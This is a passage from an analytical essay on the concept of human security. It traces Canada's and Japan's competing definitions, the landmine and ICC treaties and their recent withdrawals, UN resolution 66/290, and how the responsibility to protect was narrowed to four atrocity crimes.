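Canada and Norway presented both treaties as successes of human security. But Krause himself reports that international action against mines began in the early 1990s and that governments applied the human security label to the ban only after concluding it. The court has an even longer history. UN lawyers finished a draft statute in July 1994, and by the end of that year the Security Council had set up temporary tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. By Gasper's test, governments would probably have concluded both treaties without the language of human security.

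Krause disagrees about the mines, arguing that the ban is hard to imagine as long as people think of security only in terms of states. This goes too far, because governments prohibited the use of poison gas in war in 1925, when hardly anyone thought of security in other terms. The landmine campaigners' argument that mines harm soldiers and farmers alike was similar to the one against gas, and it came from the laws of war.

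Axworthy was already speaking of human security during the Ottawa process, so the idea may have helped commit the ministry to a risky promise. However, the 1997 article still defined the term broadly. It seems more likely that the success with landmines shaped Canada's definition than that the definition produced the ban.

The term "human security" became more useful to Canada after the landmine campaign had succeeded, when it wanted to build a lasting programme. In May 1998 Axworthy and the Norwegian foreign minister, Knut Vollebæk, signed the Lysøen Declaration, a partnership on human security. A year later, in Norway, they and other foreign ministers founded the Human Security Network. Canada, Norway and Switzerland led it. Other members included Austria, Chile, Greece, Ireland, Jordan, Mali, the Netherlands and Thailand, with South Africa as an observer. Japan, the main sponsor of the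 broad definition, was not a member, and neither was any permanent member of the Security Council. The ministers met once a year and coordinated their positions in other organisations, but the Network had no secretariat of its own.

Krause describes how the Network's members brought policies they already favoured. Switzerland promoted the laws of war, Canada turned to child soldiers, and Austria for a time pushed human rights education. Education is not closely related to freedom from fear, so even the group most associated with the narrow definition did not apply it strictly. The label still helped a foreign minister to explain why these causes belonged together. According to Axworthy's *On Terrorism and Iraq* (2002), the Network issued a statement after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that focused on the danger to individuals and called for international answers instead of retaliation.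 The United States and its allies were by then at war in Afghanistan.

Switzerland, Canada and Norway, which had also backed the landmine ban, took up small arms under the same label as the logical next step. But the UN conference on small arms in July 2001 worked by consensus, and the United States refused any limits on civilian gun ownership or on supplying arms to rebel groups. Delegates agreed only on a programme of action without legal force. Guns also have many lawful uses, which would have made a treaty difficult in any forum. Even so, the label evidently could not make up for the lack of a group of willing states, a voting rule and a single weapon that governments were prepared to give up.

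### A report that counted only violence

The narrow definition also led to a research programme. After leaving politics, Axworthy took a post at the University of British Columbia. Andrew Mack, a former UN official, set up the Human Security Centre there with money from Canada and four European governments, and it published its first *Human Security Report* in 2005.

Mack's team left out hunger and disease partly because other organisations already published annual reports on poverty, malnutrition and the environment, while nobody was tracking violence worldwide as thoroughly. The team also thought that a concept covering both genocide and affronts to personal dignity might suit advocates but was of little use for analysing policy. It added that researchers had rarely used UNDP's definition to guide their work. But it called the broad and narrow definitions complementary, and accepted that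 hunger, disease and violence are probably connected in poor countries.

The researchers measured armed conflicts, deaths in battle, genocides, military coups and refugee flows. Most existing data covered only wars in which at least one side was a government, so the team commissioned Uppsala University in Sweden to also count fighting between militias or ethnic groups and massacres of unarmed civilians. The researchers found, to many readers' surprise, that the number of armed conflicts had fallen by more than 40% since 1992 and that far fewer people died in battle in the average conflict than in 1950. They attributed much of the decline to UN peacemaking after the Cold War.

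The choice of what to count made this finding possible, since no one could have drawn a comparable trend line for all seven of UNDP's categories. But a count of battle deaths leaves out the many people in poor countries who die of disease and hunger because of a war. Mack's team devoted a chapter to these indirect deaths. It later disputed an estimate by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, that the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its aftermath had caused 5.4 million deaths, most of them from disease. The team argued that the estimate assumed too low a death rate before the war. The downward trend did not last. In 2024 Uppsala counted 61 conflicts involving a government, the most since 1946.

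### Canada drops the term

Stephen Harper's Conservatives won the election of January 2006, and over the next few years the government stopped using the language of human security. The foreign ministry renamed its Human Security Program after Glyn Berry, a Canadian diplomat killed in Afghanistan. In July 2009 the Ottawa newspaper *Embassy* reported that political staff had told diplomats to avoid certain expressions, so that "child soldiers", for instance, became "children in armed conflict". The political scientist Charli Carpenter quotes Mary Martin and Taylor Owen's finding, on the blog Duck of Minerva, that "human security" was among the terms the Canadian government had blacklisted. Martin and Owen also thought the Network had become increasingly marginal by 2010, according to Christou's *The European Union's Human Security Discourse*.

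The change of government was only one cause. Axworthy had left office more than five years earlier, and after September 2001 his successors focused mainly on terrorism and keeping the American border open. Krause noted the return of the traditionalists while the Liberals were still in power. When the Liberals came back in 2015, they did not make human security the theme of their foreign policy again.

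Harper's government kept Canada in both treaties. Leaving would have required formal notice to the UN and a public explanation, while dropping a phrase required only an instruction to staff.

### The landmine ban since 2025

For 25 years no member left the landmine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly called on their countries to leave (Ukrinform, *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*), and Finland later joined them. All five are close to Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 (Donmez, 2025, *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*). Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ban lifted*), and Poland's in February. Arms Control Association's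 *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, signed a law on withdrawing from the landmine treaty in July 2025, but the treaty keeps a country at war bound until the war ends. Ukraine has therefore told the UN that it is suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for. The other members affirmed at their December 2025 meeting that Ukraine could not do this. In *States Parties Affirm*, Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, warned that accepting a suspension would let governments set aside their duties in wartime, when civilians need them most.

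The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Five left and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, so it now has 162. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026) presented Lebanon's accession as a sign of the treaty's resilience. Members have destroyed more than 53 million mines. Even so, mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). More than a quarter of the casualties were in Myanmar, which is not a member and where both the army and its opponents lay mines. Campaigners also found that Ukraine had used mines.

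HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026), from the research service of Canada's parliament, notes that observers credit the treaty with smaller stockpiles, more clearance and fewer civilian casualties. The withdrawals don't refute this, but they do support Krause's warning that governments under pressure return to traditional security. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, and all five withdrawing countries now consider defending their borders more urgent than the danger their own mines will pose to civilians. Governments that did not expect to need mines had accepted strict duties because the ban was narrow. Once they did expect to need mines, they had no milder version of the treaty to fall back on.

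### The court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court has 125 members, but the United States opposes it. In 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Israel is not a member, but the judges hold that the court may try people of any citizenship for crimes committed on a member's territory, and they had accepted Palestine as a member. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on court officials, and the United States has since used it against more than a dozen people.

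In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle what he described as the court's threat to American sovereignty. On 22 September Trump called on every member to withdraw (Anderson 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, quotes Rubio's ultimatum: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." American companies and individuals may no longer do business with the court, except under temporary licences. One licence permits the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until April 2027, to give its members time to meet American demands (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*).

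Since September 2025, five countries have announced that they will leave the International Criminal Court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, called the court a tool of neocolonial repression. The court confirmed in July 2026 that their one-year notice period had begun, according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). Chad and Venezuela followed that summer. According to Quell's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026), an American official telephoned Chad's government on 23 July to ask it to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced four days later that it would leave. Hungary had said in 2025 that it would leave, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government. Only Burundi, in 2017, and the Philippines, in 2019, have completed a withdrawal.

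After a country leaves the International Criminal Court, the court can still prosecute crimes committed there while it was a member. Rodrigo Duterte, who withdrew the Philippines as president, is in the court's custody on charges of crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs, many of which took place before the withdrawal took effect. This may deter some governments from leaving, since doing so protects them only from prosecution for future crimes.

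The members have supported the court in their official statements. In ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, their governing bureau asked the United States to revoke the sanctions. They also moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague because, according to ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away. It is less clear what they will do if their own banks and suppliers have to choose between the court and the American market.

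The United States campaigns against the court because judges whose authority it never accepted could try Americans and Israelis. It does not claim that war crimes are too broad a subject for an international court, so removing an offence or two from the statute would not meet its objection.

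## Japan's trust fund and the General Assembly's 2012 definition

Japan took up human security at about the same time as Canada, but it chose the broad version and funded it. In December 1998 the prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, promised in a speech in Hanoi to set up a trust fund for human security at the UN. The Asian financial crisis had begun the year before. Millions of people in Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea had lost their jobs, and falling exchange rates had pushed families back into poverty. Obuchi spoke of threats to human survival, life and dignity, which made sense to listeners who had just seen this happen.

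The broad definition also suited Japan's means. Its constitution renounces war, and it had received little thanks for giving some $13 billion towards the 1991 Gulf War without sending troops to fight. A policy centred on violence would sooner or later have required Japan to send soldiers, or at least to support other countries' use of force. Work on hunger and disease needed money, and Japan was the world's largest aid donor for most of the 1990s. Canada's choice of freedom from fear had likewise followed its own strengths.

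Japan founded the UN Trust Fund for Human Security in March 1999 with about ¥500 million. UN agencies apply to the fund for grants, and the Human Security Unit has managed it since 2004. The yearly figures in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *The United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security* (2021) fall steeply after the first few years.

| Fiscal years | Japan's total contribution | Average per year |
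|---|---|---|
| 1998 | ¥0.5 billion ($5 million) | ¥0.5 billion |
| 1999–2002 | ¥22.3 billion ($198 million) | ¥5.6 billion |
| 2003–2005 | ¥8.7 billion ($77 million) | ¥2.9 billion |
| 2006–2009 | ¥7.4 billion ($67 million) | ¥1.9 billion |
| 2010–2012 | ¥2.9 billion ($35 million) | ¥1.0 billion |
| 2013–2019 | ¥5.6 billion ($55 million) | ¥0.8 billion |

Japan gave the trust fund about $436 million over 22 fiscal years, while Haq's team had wanted a fund of $250 billion a year. The first large payment, in fiscal 1999, was for rebuilding Kosovo and East Timor and helping refugees return. The fund was based on the broad definition of human security, but it first dealt with the effects of the kind of violence that Canada wanted to focus on. In practice, the broad and narrow definitions overlapped more than their sponsors suggested in speeches.

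Japan's annual contribution to the trust fund fell by more than 90 percent between its peak in fiscal 2001 and fiscal 2019. Most of the fall came before the General Assembly agreed in 2012 on what human security meant, and contributions did not recover afterwards.

### The commission and the "vital core"

Japan also initiated the Commission on Human Security, which grew out of the UN's Millennium Summit in 2000 and tried to define the concept. Japan's foreign ministry was the main funder, with support from Sweden, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation. The commission's chairs were Sadako Ogata, who had just finished ten years as UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and Amartya Sen, who had advised Haq in 1994. Its 2003 report covered violent conflict and its aftermath, people forced to move, economic insecurity, health care and education.

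The Commission on Human Security defined human security as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enhance people's freedom and fulfilment. The vital core is a set of elementary rights and freedoms. A threat to it counts if it is both critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread). The commissioners declined to list the threats because people in different societies regard different things as vital.

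Frene Ginwala, a commissioner and former speaker of South Africa's parliament, explained this choice to the General Assembly in 2011. According to the United Nations' *In World of Unpredictable Threats, Expanded Concept of Security Needed* (2011), she said that people had commonly assumed conflict to be the greatest threat to Africans. The commissioners doubted this and carried out a study, which pointed overwhelmingly to social and economic problems instead. She added that a new study would probably produce different priorities. This is a good argument against a permanent list, but it also means that the commission proposed a threshold without specifying how severe a threat must be to meet it.

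### Does a threshold settle which threats count?

Taylor Owen thought a threshold could end the quarrel between the broad and narrow camps. In *Measuring Human Security*, Owen (2003) pointed out that researchers already had six methods of measuring the concept, and that all of them had the same problem, which was that the more kinds of harm a definition includes, the harder it is to measure anything meaningful. The next year, in the journal *Security Dialogue*, Owen proposed using severity instead of cause to decide which threats count. In *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security*, Owen (2004) argued that the threshold would, for example, include some human rights abuses and exclude others.

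The rule shortens UNDP's list, which partly answers Roland Paris's complaint that almost any misfortune could count as a threat to human security. A German car worker's job loss would fall below any reasonable threshold if the worker draws unemployment benefit, and so would the gradual loss of a traditional language. The rule also covers unintended disasters, which MacFarlane and Khong leave out.

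Other cases are harder. If a government tortures thirty dissidents, the harm is severe but not widespread, so a strict reading of the commission's definition would exclude it, although Haq's team had named repression in its short definition. Rising seas may make a Pacific island uninhabitable in fifty years, and a test of severity doesn't establish how to weigh a disaster decades away.

Malaria was killing about 655,000 people a year in 2012, so it was clearly both severe and widespread, but the threshold doesn't determine what should follow when a problem meets it. On the morning the UN General Assembly adopted its text on human security, it first adopted a separate resolution on malaria. Liberia's delegate introduced that resolution as a matter of health, aid and lives saved, and did not mention human security.

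The Human Security Network, which Canada and Norway had founded, provides the best evidence of how the threshold works. By June 2012 Jordan chaired it and Canada was no longer a member. According to the United Nations' *Human Security 'More than an Abstract Concept'*, Jordan's ambassador used the commission's test, saying that threats to human security were critical and pervasive, and gave as examples pollution, natural and man-made disasters, armed conflict, hunger, poor health, financial crises and violations of human rights. This list is nearly as long as UNDP's original, although it came from a group once associated with the narrow version. Jordan also opposed any general ranking of the threats, since they reinforce one another.

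A threshold excludes the least serious threats but leaves most of the disagreement about the rest unresolved. Where to set the threshold is still a judgement, and people who use the concept have not agreed on it. According to Zwitter's *Human Security Measurement*, there is still no common understanding of which threats count, despite all the work on indicators and thresholds.

Owen's more useful suggestion may be to map threats district by district, so that researchers measure only what matters in each place. The political scientist Amitav Acharya had tried something similar in two poor, conflict-affected regions of India. He said in the 2011 debate that people there feared poverty, corruption and unemployment more than the fighting, and feared the army as much as the militants. Researchers could not have predicted these fears from a general threshold.

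### Seven years from a promise to a text

World leaders first collectively addressed human security at the UN's World Summit in September 2005. In paragraph 143 of the summit's outcome document, a few paragraphs after their commitment on the responsibility to protect, they recognised that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want. They committed themselves only to "discussing and defining the notion of human security in the General Assembly".

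The Assembly held its first debate on human security in May 2008 and its second in May 2010. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Human Security Debate* (2010), Jamaica's ambassador called human security "an emerging theme, but not an accepted norm under international law" and asked who had approved its use throughout the UN's work. India's ambassador insisted there could be no place for interventionism. Libya's delegate said governments should determine for themselves what threatened their citizens. Ten months later the Security Council authorised force in Libya to protect civilians, and governments that already distrusted the concept became more anxious to keep it separate from military action.

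In July 2010 the Assembly asked the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, to collect governments' views on human security, including a possible definition. Only ten governments sent their own written views, including Japan, Cuba, Egypt, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Human Security Network and a group of Pacific island states sent joint ones. Ban's staff also held five informal consultations. In the United Nations' *Follow-up to General Assembly resolution 64/291 on human security* (2012), Ban proposed twelve points as a "common understanding", a looser aim than the definition leaders had promised in 2005.

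Cuba's delegate pointed out the change in the June 2012 debate, and Russia's said that a clear definition would be a firmer basis for future work. Supporters of the concept preferred the looser wording. Switzerland's ambassador advised against a precise "scientific" or legal definition because it could limit the concept's use. This gives some support to Paris's view that the coalition behind human security had an interest in leaving it vague. The doubters wanted precision because they feared that powerful states would use a vague term as an excuse to intervene.

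Japan and Jordan then led three months of negotiations. Nine governments sponsored the draft resolution, and sixteen more joined them before the General Assembly adopted it. None of the 25 was European, although Norway, Austria and Switzerland still belonged to the Human Security Network.

### What governments agreed

On 10 September 2012 the UN General Assembly adopted *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security*, its resolution 66/290, without a vote. The resolution's third paragraph describes human security as an approach to help governments identify and address "widespread and cross-cutting challenges" to people's survival, livelihood and dignity, and then sets out eight clauses.

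| Clause | What governments agreed | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | People have a right to live free from poverty and despair, and are entitled to both freedoms | Keeps the broad range of threats |
| (b) | Responses should focus on people, fit the local situation and aim at prevention | Favours development work over emergency action |
| (c) | Peace, development and human rights depend on one another, and all kinds of rights count equally | Avoids ranking |
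| (d) | Human security is distinct from R2P | Separates it from the four crimes |
| (e) | Human security does not involve force or coercive measures, and does not replace state security | Excludes sanctions as well as armies |
| (f) | National ownership is the basis | Lets each government choose its own solutions |
| (g) | Governments have primary responsibility, and others help at their request | Prevents uninvited help |
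| (h) | Human security respects sovereignty and creates no additional legal obligations | Adds no duties |

The resolution keeps the word "widespread" from the commission's definition but drops "critical", so it has no explicit test of severity. It covers about as broad a range of threats as UNDP's 1994 definition, but it is very narrow on means and duties. If a government denies a famine and turns away foreign food, clause (a) entitles its starving citizens to freedom from want, but clauses (g) and (h) require outsiders to wait until the government asks for help.

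The negotiators made the text more cautious than Ban's twelve points. Ban had ruled out force, and they also ruled out coercive measures. Ban had written that human security and state security depended on each other, but they kept only the statement that human security does not replace state security. Ban's draft gave governments the "primary role" in protecting their citizens and the international community a "responsibility" to support them. The final text gives the responsibility to governments and only a role to the international community. Ban had also asked the Assembly to support the use of human security throughout the UN's work, with a progress report every two years. The Assembly agreed to continue its discussion and requested one report.

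In paragraphs outside the definition, governments acknowledged the trust fund's contribution, invited one another to consider giving to it, and affirmed that every project it funds needs the consent of the country where it takes place. They did not give human security any money from the UN's regular budget.

### What the sceptical governments feared

India's ambassador had warned in June against the "securitization of the economic and social discourse". The worry had a basis in the UN's rules, which let the Security Council issue binding orders on security matters. If governments accepted hunger as a security matter, the Council might claim authority over it.

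Venezuela's delegate said that the concept must not become a "Trojan Horse" for moving subjects from the Assembly to the Council. Egypt wanted only the Assembly to deal with it. Costa Rica, a member of the Network and a sponsor of the resolution, also worried about treating human rights as a security issue. Haq had hoped that the word "security" would bring development the money and urgency that armies enjoyed, while these governments feared that it would also bring the Council's powers. So far it has brought development little of that money or urgency, and little use of the Council's powers.

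These governments rarely objected to the range of threats. After the adoption, China's delegate told the General Assembly that human security was essentially a development issue. Pakistan's delegate welcomed the separation from R2P and regretted only that the text omitted the right to development. Syria, in the second year of a civil war, joined the consensus but insisted that individual security could not take priority over state security. Freedom from want was the safer half of the concept for such governments because it mostly concerned aid they might receive, whereas freedom from fear could concern the conduct of their own police and soldiers.

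Russia went further and did not join the consensus. Its delegate said the text neglected many of Russia's proposals and doubted that the UN needed the concept at all. But Russia did not ask for a vote, so the resolution passed without one.

The United States and the European Union objected from the other side of the debate. The American delegate thought the text gave too little weight to human rights abuses, discrimination and conflict, and objected to its selective references to the UN Charter. The EU's delegate insisted that coercive measures, including sanctions, must remain available to make states respect human rights. Both still accepted the resolution.

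In these negotiations, governments kept the long list of threats with hardly any argument and spent most of their effort removing anything that could bind them or justify intervention. There is little evidence that the breadth of the definition put them off. A narrower one would probably have met more resistance, because a text about violence alone would have had to cover violence by governments.

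The resolution did not lead to much further agreement. In June 2014 the Assembly held a debate on human security and the development goals that would apply from 2015. Its president, John Ashe, described the debate as being about billions of people caught in poverty and insecurity (UN News, *Human security approach essential to tackling 21st century challenges*, 2014). The Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted the following year, cover hunger, health, work, the environment and violence, but do not use the term "human security".

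### What the fund pays for

The Pacific Climate Change Migration and Human Security programme, which the trust fund has supported, is a good example of the concept in use. Storms and rising seas are forcing some island communities to consider moving, and the programme helps governments to forecast who may have to move and to plan the relocation of whole communities. Moving a village raises questions about land, jobs and legal rights, so four UN bodies share the work, with responsibilities for migration, labour, human rights, and economic cooperation in Asia and the Pacific. In 2023 the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum endorsed a non-binding regional framework on climate mobility that the programme had helped to prepare.

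The programme fits the 2012 text closely because it aims at prevention, covers several kinds of threat and works through governments that want the help. By Gasper's test, some of the work would probably have happened anyway, since climate adaptation has its own funds and migration its own agency. The human security funding seems to have helped mainly by paying for the agencies to plan together.

The UN Trust Fund for Human Security's *A Fund for our times and tomorrow's challenges* reports 325 programmes so far in more than 110 countries, compared with 257 projects in 99 countries and regions at the end of 2019. The fund's managers now present it as a source of seed money. They make small grants for analysis and trials and larger ones for full programmes, and encourage governments, aid agencies and companies to contribute. They estimate that this has raised another $116 million.

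They also say that the programmes have reached more than 108 million people. Japan's contributions up to fiscal 2019 come to only about four dollars for each of them, so the help many people received was probably fairly slight. Supporting the claim that such integrated programmes consistently work better than separate ones would require a comparison with similar places where agencies worked separately, and the fund's brochure contains no such comparison.

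Japan is still the main donor, though a few other governments, including Thailand and Slovenia, have given small amounts. At a May 2026 meeting of the Group of Friends of Human Security, a group of supportive governments, Japan's ambassador stressed the need for more donors, according to *The 8th Meeting of the Group of Friends of Human Security* (2026), published by Japan's Permanent Mission to the UN. The guest speaker was Knut Vollebæk, a founder of the narrow version of human security who signed the Lysøen Declaration with Axworthy in 1998. He now chairs the UN's advisory board on human security and was helping to promote the broad version.

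At the same meeting Japan introduced the Human Security Award to make the concept better known. At the first ceremony, held at UN headquarters on 22 June 2026, Japan, Costa Rica and Senegal, which chair the Group of Friends, gave trophies to six projects run by UN agencies (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *"2026 Human Security Awards" Ceremony*, 2026). The six were the Pacific programme and projects in Ecuador, Ghana, Nepal, Senegal and Syria.

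The winning project in Ecuador deals with violence, which the narrow version of human security was meant to cover. Ecuador's president declared an internal armed conflict with criminal gangs in January 2024 and sent soldiers against them. The UN project holds seminars with women and young people and aims to shift the approach from "repression" to "prevention". Under the 2012 text, the UN agencies can offer this alternative only while the government consents.

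The fund is also looking for donors at a bad time. Development aid fell by 23% in 2025 and could fall by a further 7% in 2026, according to OECD figures cited by the UN Trust Fund for Human Security (2026). Governments cutting their own aid programmes have little reason to start paying into a fund that Japan has supported almost alone since 1999.

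## How the responsibility to protect was cut down to four crimes

When the UN General Assembly described human security in 2012, its members insisted that the responsibility to protect was something different. But the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had discussed the two subjects together in September 1999, when he spoke to the Assembly about "the prospects for human security and intervention in the next century". He asked governments to agree on what to do when a state murders its own people or stands by while others murder them.

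### The question Annan asked

Annan was thinking of two opposite kinds of failure. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people close to the government were planning genocide, and UN troops were already in the country, but the Council refused to act. The following year Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, a town the Council had declared a "safe area". In Kosovo in 1999, by contrast, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population, and critics alleged that the bombing had led to more killing than it prevented.

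In 2000 Annan asked critics of the Kosovo war how the UN should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Humanitarian intervention here meant sending armed forces into a country without its government's consent to save people there. Bernard Kouchner, a French doctor and politician, had argued for a right to do this since the late 1980s. Western governments often praised the idea but rarely acted on it. Many former colonies detested it because the colonial powers had also claimed humane motives.

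### What the commission proposed in 2001

Axworthy, then in his last weeks as Canada's foreign minister, responded in September 2000 by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, an independent body of twelve people. Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister of Australia, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, chaired it. The other members included Cyril Ramaphosa, later president of South Africa, and a German general who had served in NATO. The commission consulted more than 200 people in twelve cities and published *The Responsibility to Protect* in December 2001.

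Governments had been arguing about whether states have a right to intervene, which frames a crisis from the intervener's point of view. The commissioners asked instead who is responsible for protecting people in danger. They answered that the people's own government is, and that the responsibility passes to other states if that government is unwilling or unable to act. They drew heavily on Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat who had argued in the 1990s that sovereignty brings duties as well as privileges.

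The commissioners divided the responsibility into three parts. States should prevent atrocities by dealing with their causes, react to them with measures ranging from sanctions to military force, and help rebuild the country afterwards. The commissioners considered prevention the most important part, but most of the controversy concerned their rules on force.

Those rules started with a test of "just cause". The commissioners thought force was justified only to halt or avert large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, which means driving an ethnic group out of an area by killing, expulsion, terror or rape. The deaths could result from a government's deliberate actions, neglect, inability to act or collapse, and the test did not require genocidal intent. The commissioners' examples included mass starvation in a collapsed state, and "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes"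 where the government could not cope or would not ask for help. They excluded systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of opponents and military coups, which they thought might call for sanctions but did not justify an invasion.

The just cause test closely resembles a threshold definition of security, because it depends on how severe the harm is and hardly at all on its cause. A government that let two million people starve while refusing foreign food would clearly have met it.

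Just cause was one of six criteria. Intervening states also had to make ending the suffering their main purpose, have good grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail, use no more force than necessary, and have a reasonable chance of doing more good than harm. The sixth criterion was the right authority, on which the commissioners nearly failed to agree.

The commissioners all wanted states to go to the Security Council first. They also asked its permanent members not to veto a rescue with majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. They disagreed about what should happen if the Council still refused. In *The Birth of R2P*, Evans (2026) recalls that Lee Hamilton, a former US congressman, joined the consensus only in the last hour of the last meeting, after the two of them had argued it out in a back room.

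As a compromise, the commissioners proposed fallbacks. States could take the case to an emergency session of the General Assembly, or a regional organisation could act and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners warned that if both options failed, some states might use other means, and the UN's reputation might suffer. They did not say that such action would be lawful.

The commissioners also endorsed a broad definition of human security that covered people's economic and social well-being. They complained that governments spent heavily on armies while failing to protect citizens from hunger, disease and crime. Evans, writing 25 years later, welcomes the way human security put people first, but calls the concept "too general to have operational utility".

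These two positions can be reconciled. The broad definition gave the commissioners a reason to care about what happens to people inside other countries, but none of their six criteria relies on it. Evans's judgement seems fair for the problem he was trying to solve, since a government can't use a list of everything that makes people insecure to decide when to send troops. It is less convincing as a judgement of the concept in general, because the broad version has mostly been used to plan aid programmes, which the commission wasn't doing.

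### Four versions of the text

The commission's report came out three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when foreign ministries were thinking mainly about terrorism. Evans thought it might be forgotten. Annan kept the idea under discussion by appointing a High-level Panel of sixteen former ministers and senior officials in 2003 to suggest reforms for the UN's sixtieth anniversary. Evans was a member, and so was Sadako Ogata, who had co-chaired the Commission on Human Security.

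The panel set out its proposals in the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), and Annan adapted them for *In larger freedom* (2005). World leaders then agreed on paragraphs 138 and 139 of the World Summit's outcome document. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* gives both paragraphs in full.

| | Commission, 2001 | High-level Panel, 2004 | Annan, March 2005 | World Summit, September 2005 |
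|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that could justify force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from state collapse or natural catastrophe | Genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, serious violations of humanitarian law | Genocide, ethnic cleansing and similar crimes against humanity | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When other states step in | The government is unwilling or unable to act | The government is powerless or unwilling to act | The government is unable or unwilling to act | The government "manifestly" fails, and peaceful means are inadequate |
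| If the Security Council is blocked | General Assembly or regional bodies, with a warning that some states may act anyway | No alternative to the Council | No alternative to the Council | Not mentioned |
| Criteria for force | Six | Five, for the Council and the Assembly to adopt | Five, for the Council to adopt | None, only decisions "on a case-by-case basis" |
| Rebuilding afterwards | One of three responsibilities | Part of the response | Not mentioned under R2P | Not mentioned |

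Two of the largest cuts came before governments had started to bargain. The panel left out natural catastrophes, although it still mentioned "deliberate starvation and exposure to disease". It also dropped the commission's list of alternatives to the Security Council, which were meant as fallbacks. The commission had listed them after writing that the task was to make the Council work better and not to find alternatives to it, a statement the panel kept almost word for word. Evans, the idea's main champion, took part in both bodies, so he had accepted these cuts a year before the summit.

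Annan tried to separate R2P from the debate over the use of force. He discussed force in his chapter on freedom from fear, and R2P in a later chapter on "freedom to live in dignity", under the rule of law. A government could therefore support R2P without first agreeing on when military intervention was justified. Annan still wanted the Council to adopt criteria for using force and to follow them in R2P cases.

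The leaders at the summit replaced a test of severity with a list of four crimes. Three of the four are defined in international law. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, war crimes are serious violations of the laws of war, and crimes against humanity are acts such as murder committed in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Ethnic cleansing is not a separate crime in law, but it nearly always involves one of the other three.

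The list excludes deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, however many there are. But it is wider than the commission's test in one respect, because it doesn't require large-scale harm and so, read literally, covers even a single war crime.

The summit text also covers more people. The commissioners had usually written of a state's duty to its "citizens", while the leaders promised to protect "populations", a term that includes refugees, migrants and minorities whose citizenship the government denies. They added a promise to prevent incitement to the four crimes and offered support for a UN early warning system.

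### Who bargained for what

The talks before the summit began badly. The United States and its allies had defended their 2003 invasion of Iraq partly as a rescue of the Iraqi people, and many governments concluded that a responsibility to protect (R2P) would give powerful countries another excuse to invade. In April 2005 Egypt's ambassador complained that it would "allow the strong to judge the weak", a remark that Luck (2009), in *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect*, quotes as typical of the time. Edward Luck, an American scholar, became the UN's special adviser on R2P in 2008, so he had a professional interest in showing that governments could overcome such doubts.

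Luck argues that rich and poor countries were both defending their sovereignty in 2005, but meant different things by it. Smaller and formerly colonised states feared for their territory, while the United States wanted to keep its freedom to decide when and where to act, and the final text had to satisfy both.

The list of crimes addressed much of the smaller states' concern. In *Building a Norm*, Luck (2010) reports that Jean Ping of Gabon, president of the General Assembly during the negotiations, recalled that the breakthrough came when Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, suggested linking R2P to a specific set of atrocity crimes. During the talks, the International Crisis Group, a research and campaigning organisation that Evans then headed, named Pakistan and Algeria as leading opponents of the draft outcome document as a whole. The narrowing therefore came from a government that wanted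 to limit what others could do in R2P's name.

Akram's suggestion also worked because governments had already accepted most of the list. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 gave the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. No government would claim a right to commit these crimes. As Luck puts it, "there is no caucus for genocide". A list that included famine or floods would have raised awkward questions about many governments' ordinary failures.

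The American ambassador, John Bolton, who had arrived that August, was more worried about duties than about scope. In a letter of 30 August that the US Mission to the United Nations (2005) sent to other delegations, he accepted that the Security Council could authorise force against a government committing atrocities. But he denied that the Council, or any state, had a legal obligation to intervene, and proposed saying that governments "stand ready" to act. He also wanted to:

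- keep open the possibility of acting without the Council's authorisation;
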